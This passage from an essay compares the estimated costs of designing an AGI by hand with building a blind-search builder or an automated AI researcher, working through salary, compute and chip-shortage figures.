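In the invented example used earlier, writing a builder costs \$20 billion and designing an AGI by hand costs \$300 billion. The builder is cheaper overall if running it costs less than \$280 billion.

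If repeating evolution costs \$$10^{23}$, as assumed, a blind search would have to be about 360 billion times as efficient as evolution to meet that limit. Shulman and Bostrom considered this level of efficiency possible, but no experiment so far gives a reason to expect it. Unless someone finds a much better search, building an AGI directly or automating the research is the better option.

The comparison is much closer for an automated researcher, because human researchers need experiments too. Salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the same is true of the \$300 billion project, people would spend \$100 billion on salaries and \$200 billion on computing. The automated researcher could therefore use up to 40% more computing than people would and still cost less. Collecting the data that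 Reed considers missing would cost about the same for both.

A shortage of chips would slow human researchers too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. It mainly reduces how much sooner the automated researcher finishes. Building the AGI directly costs less only if the automated researcher needs considerably more computing for its experiments than people do. If it needed twice as much, the total would be \$420 billion, and direct building would cost less, although it would take far more human design work.
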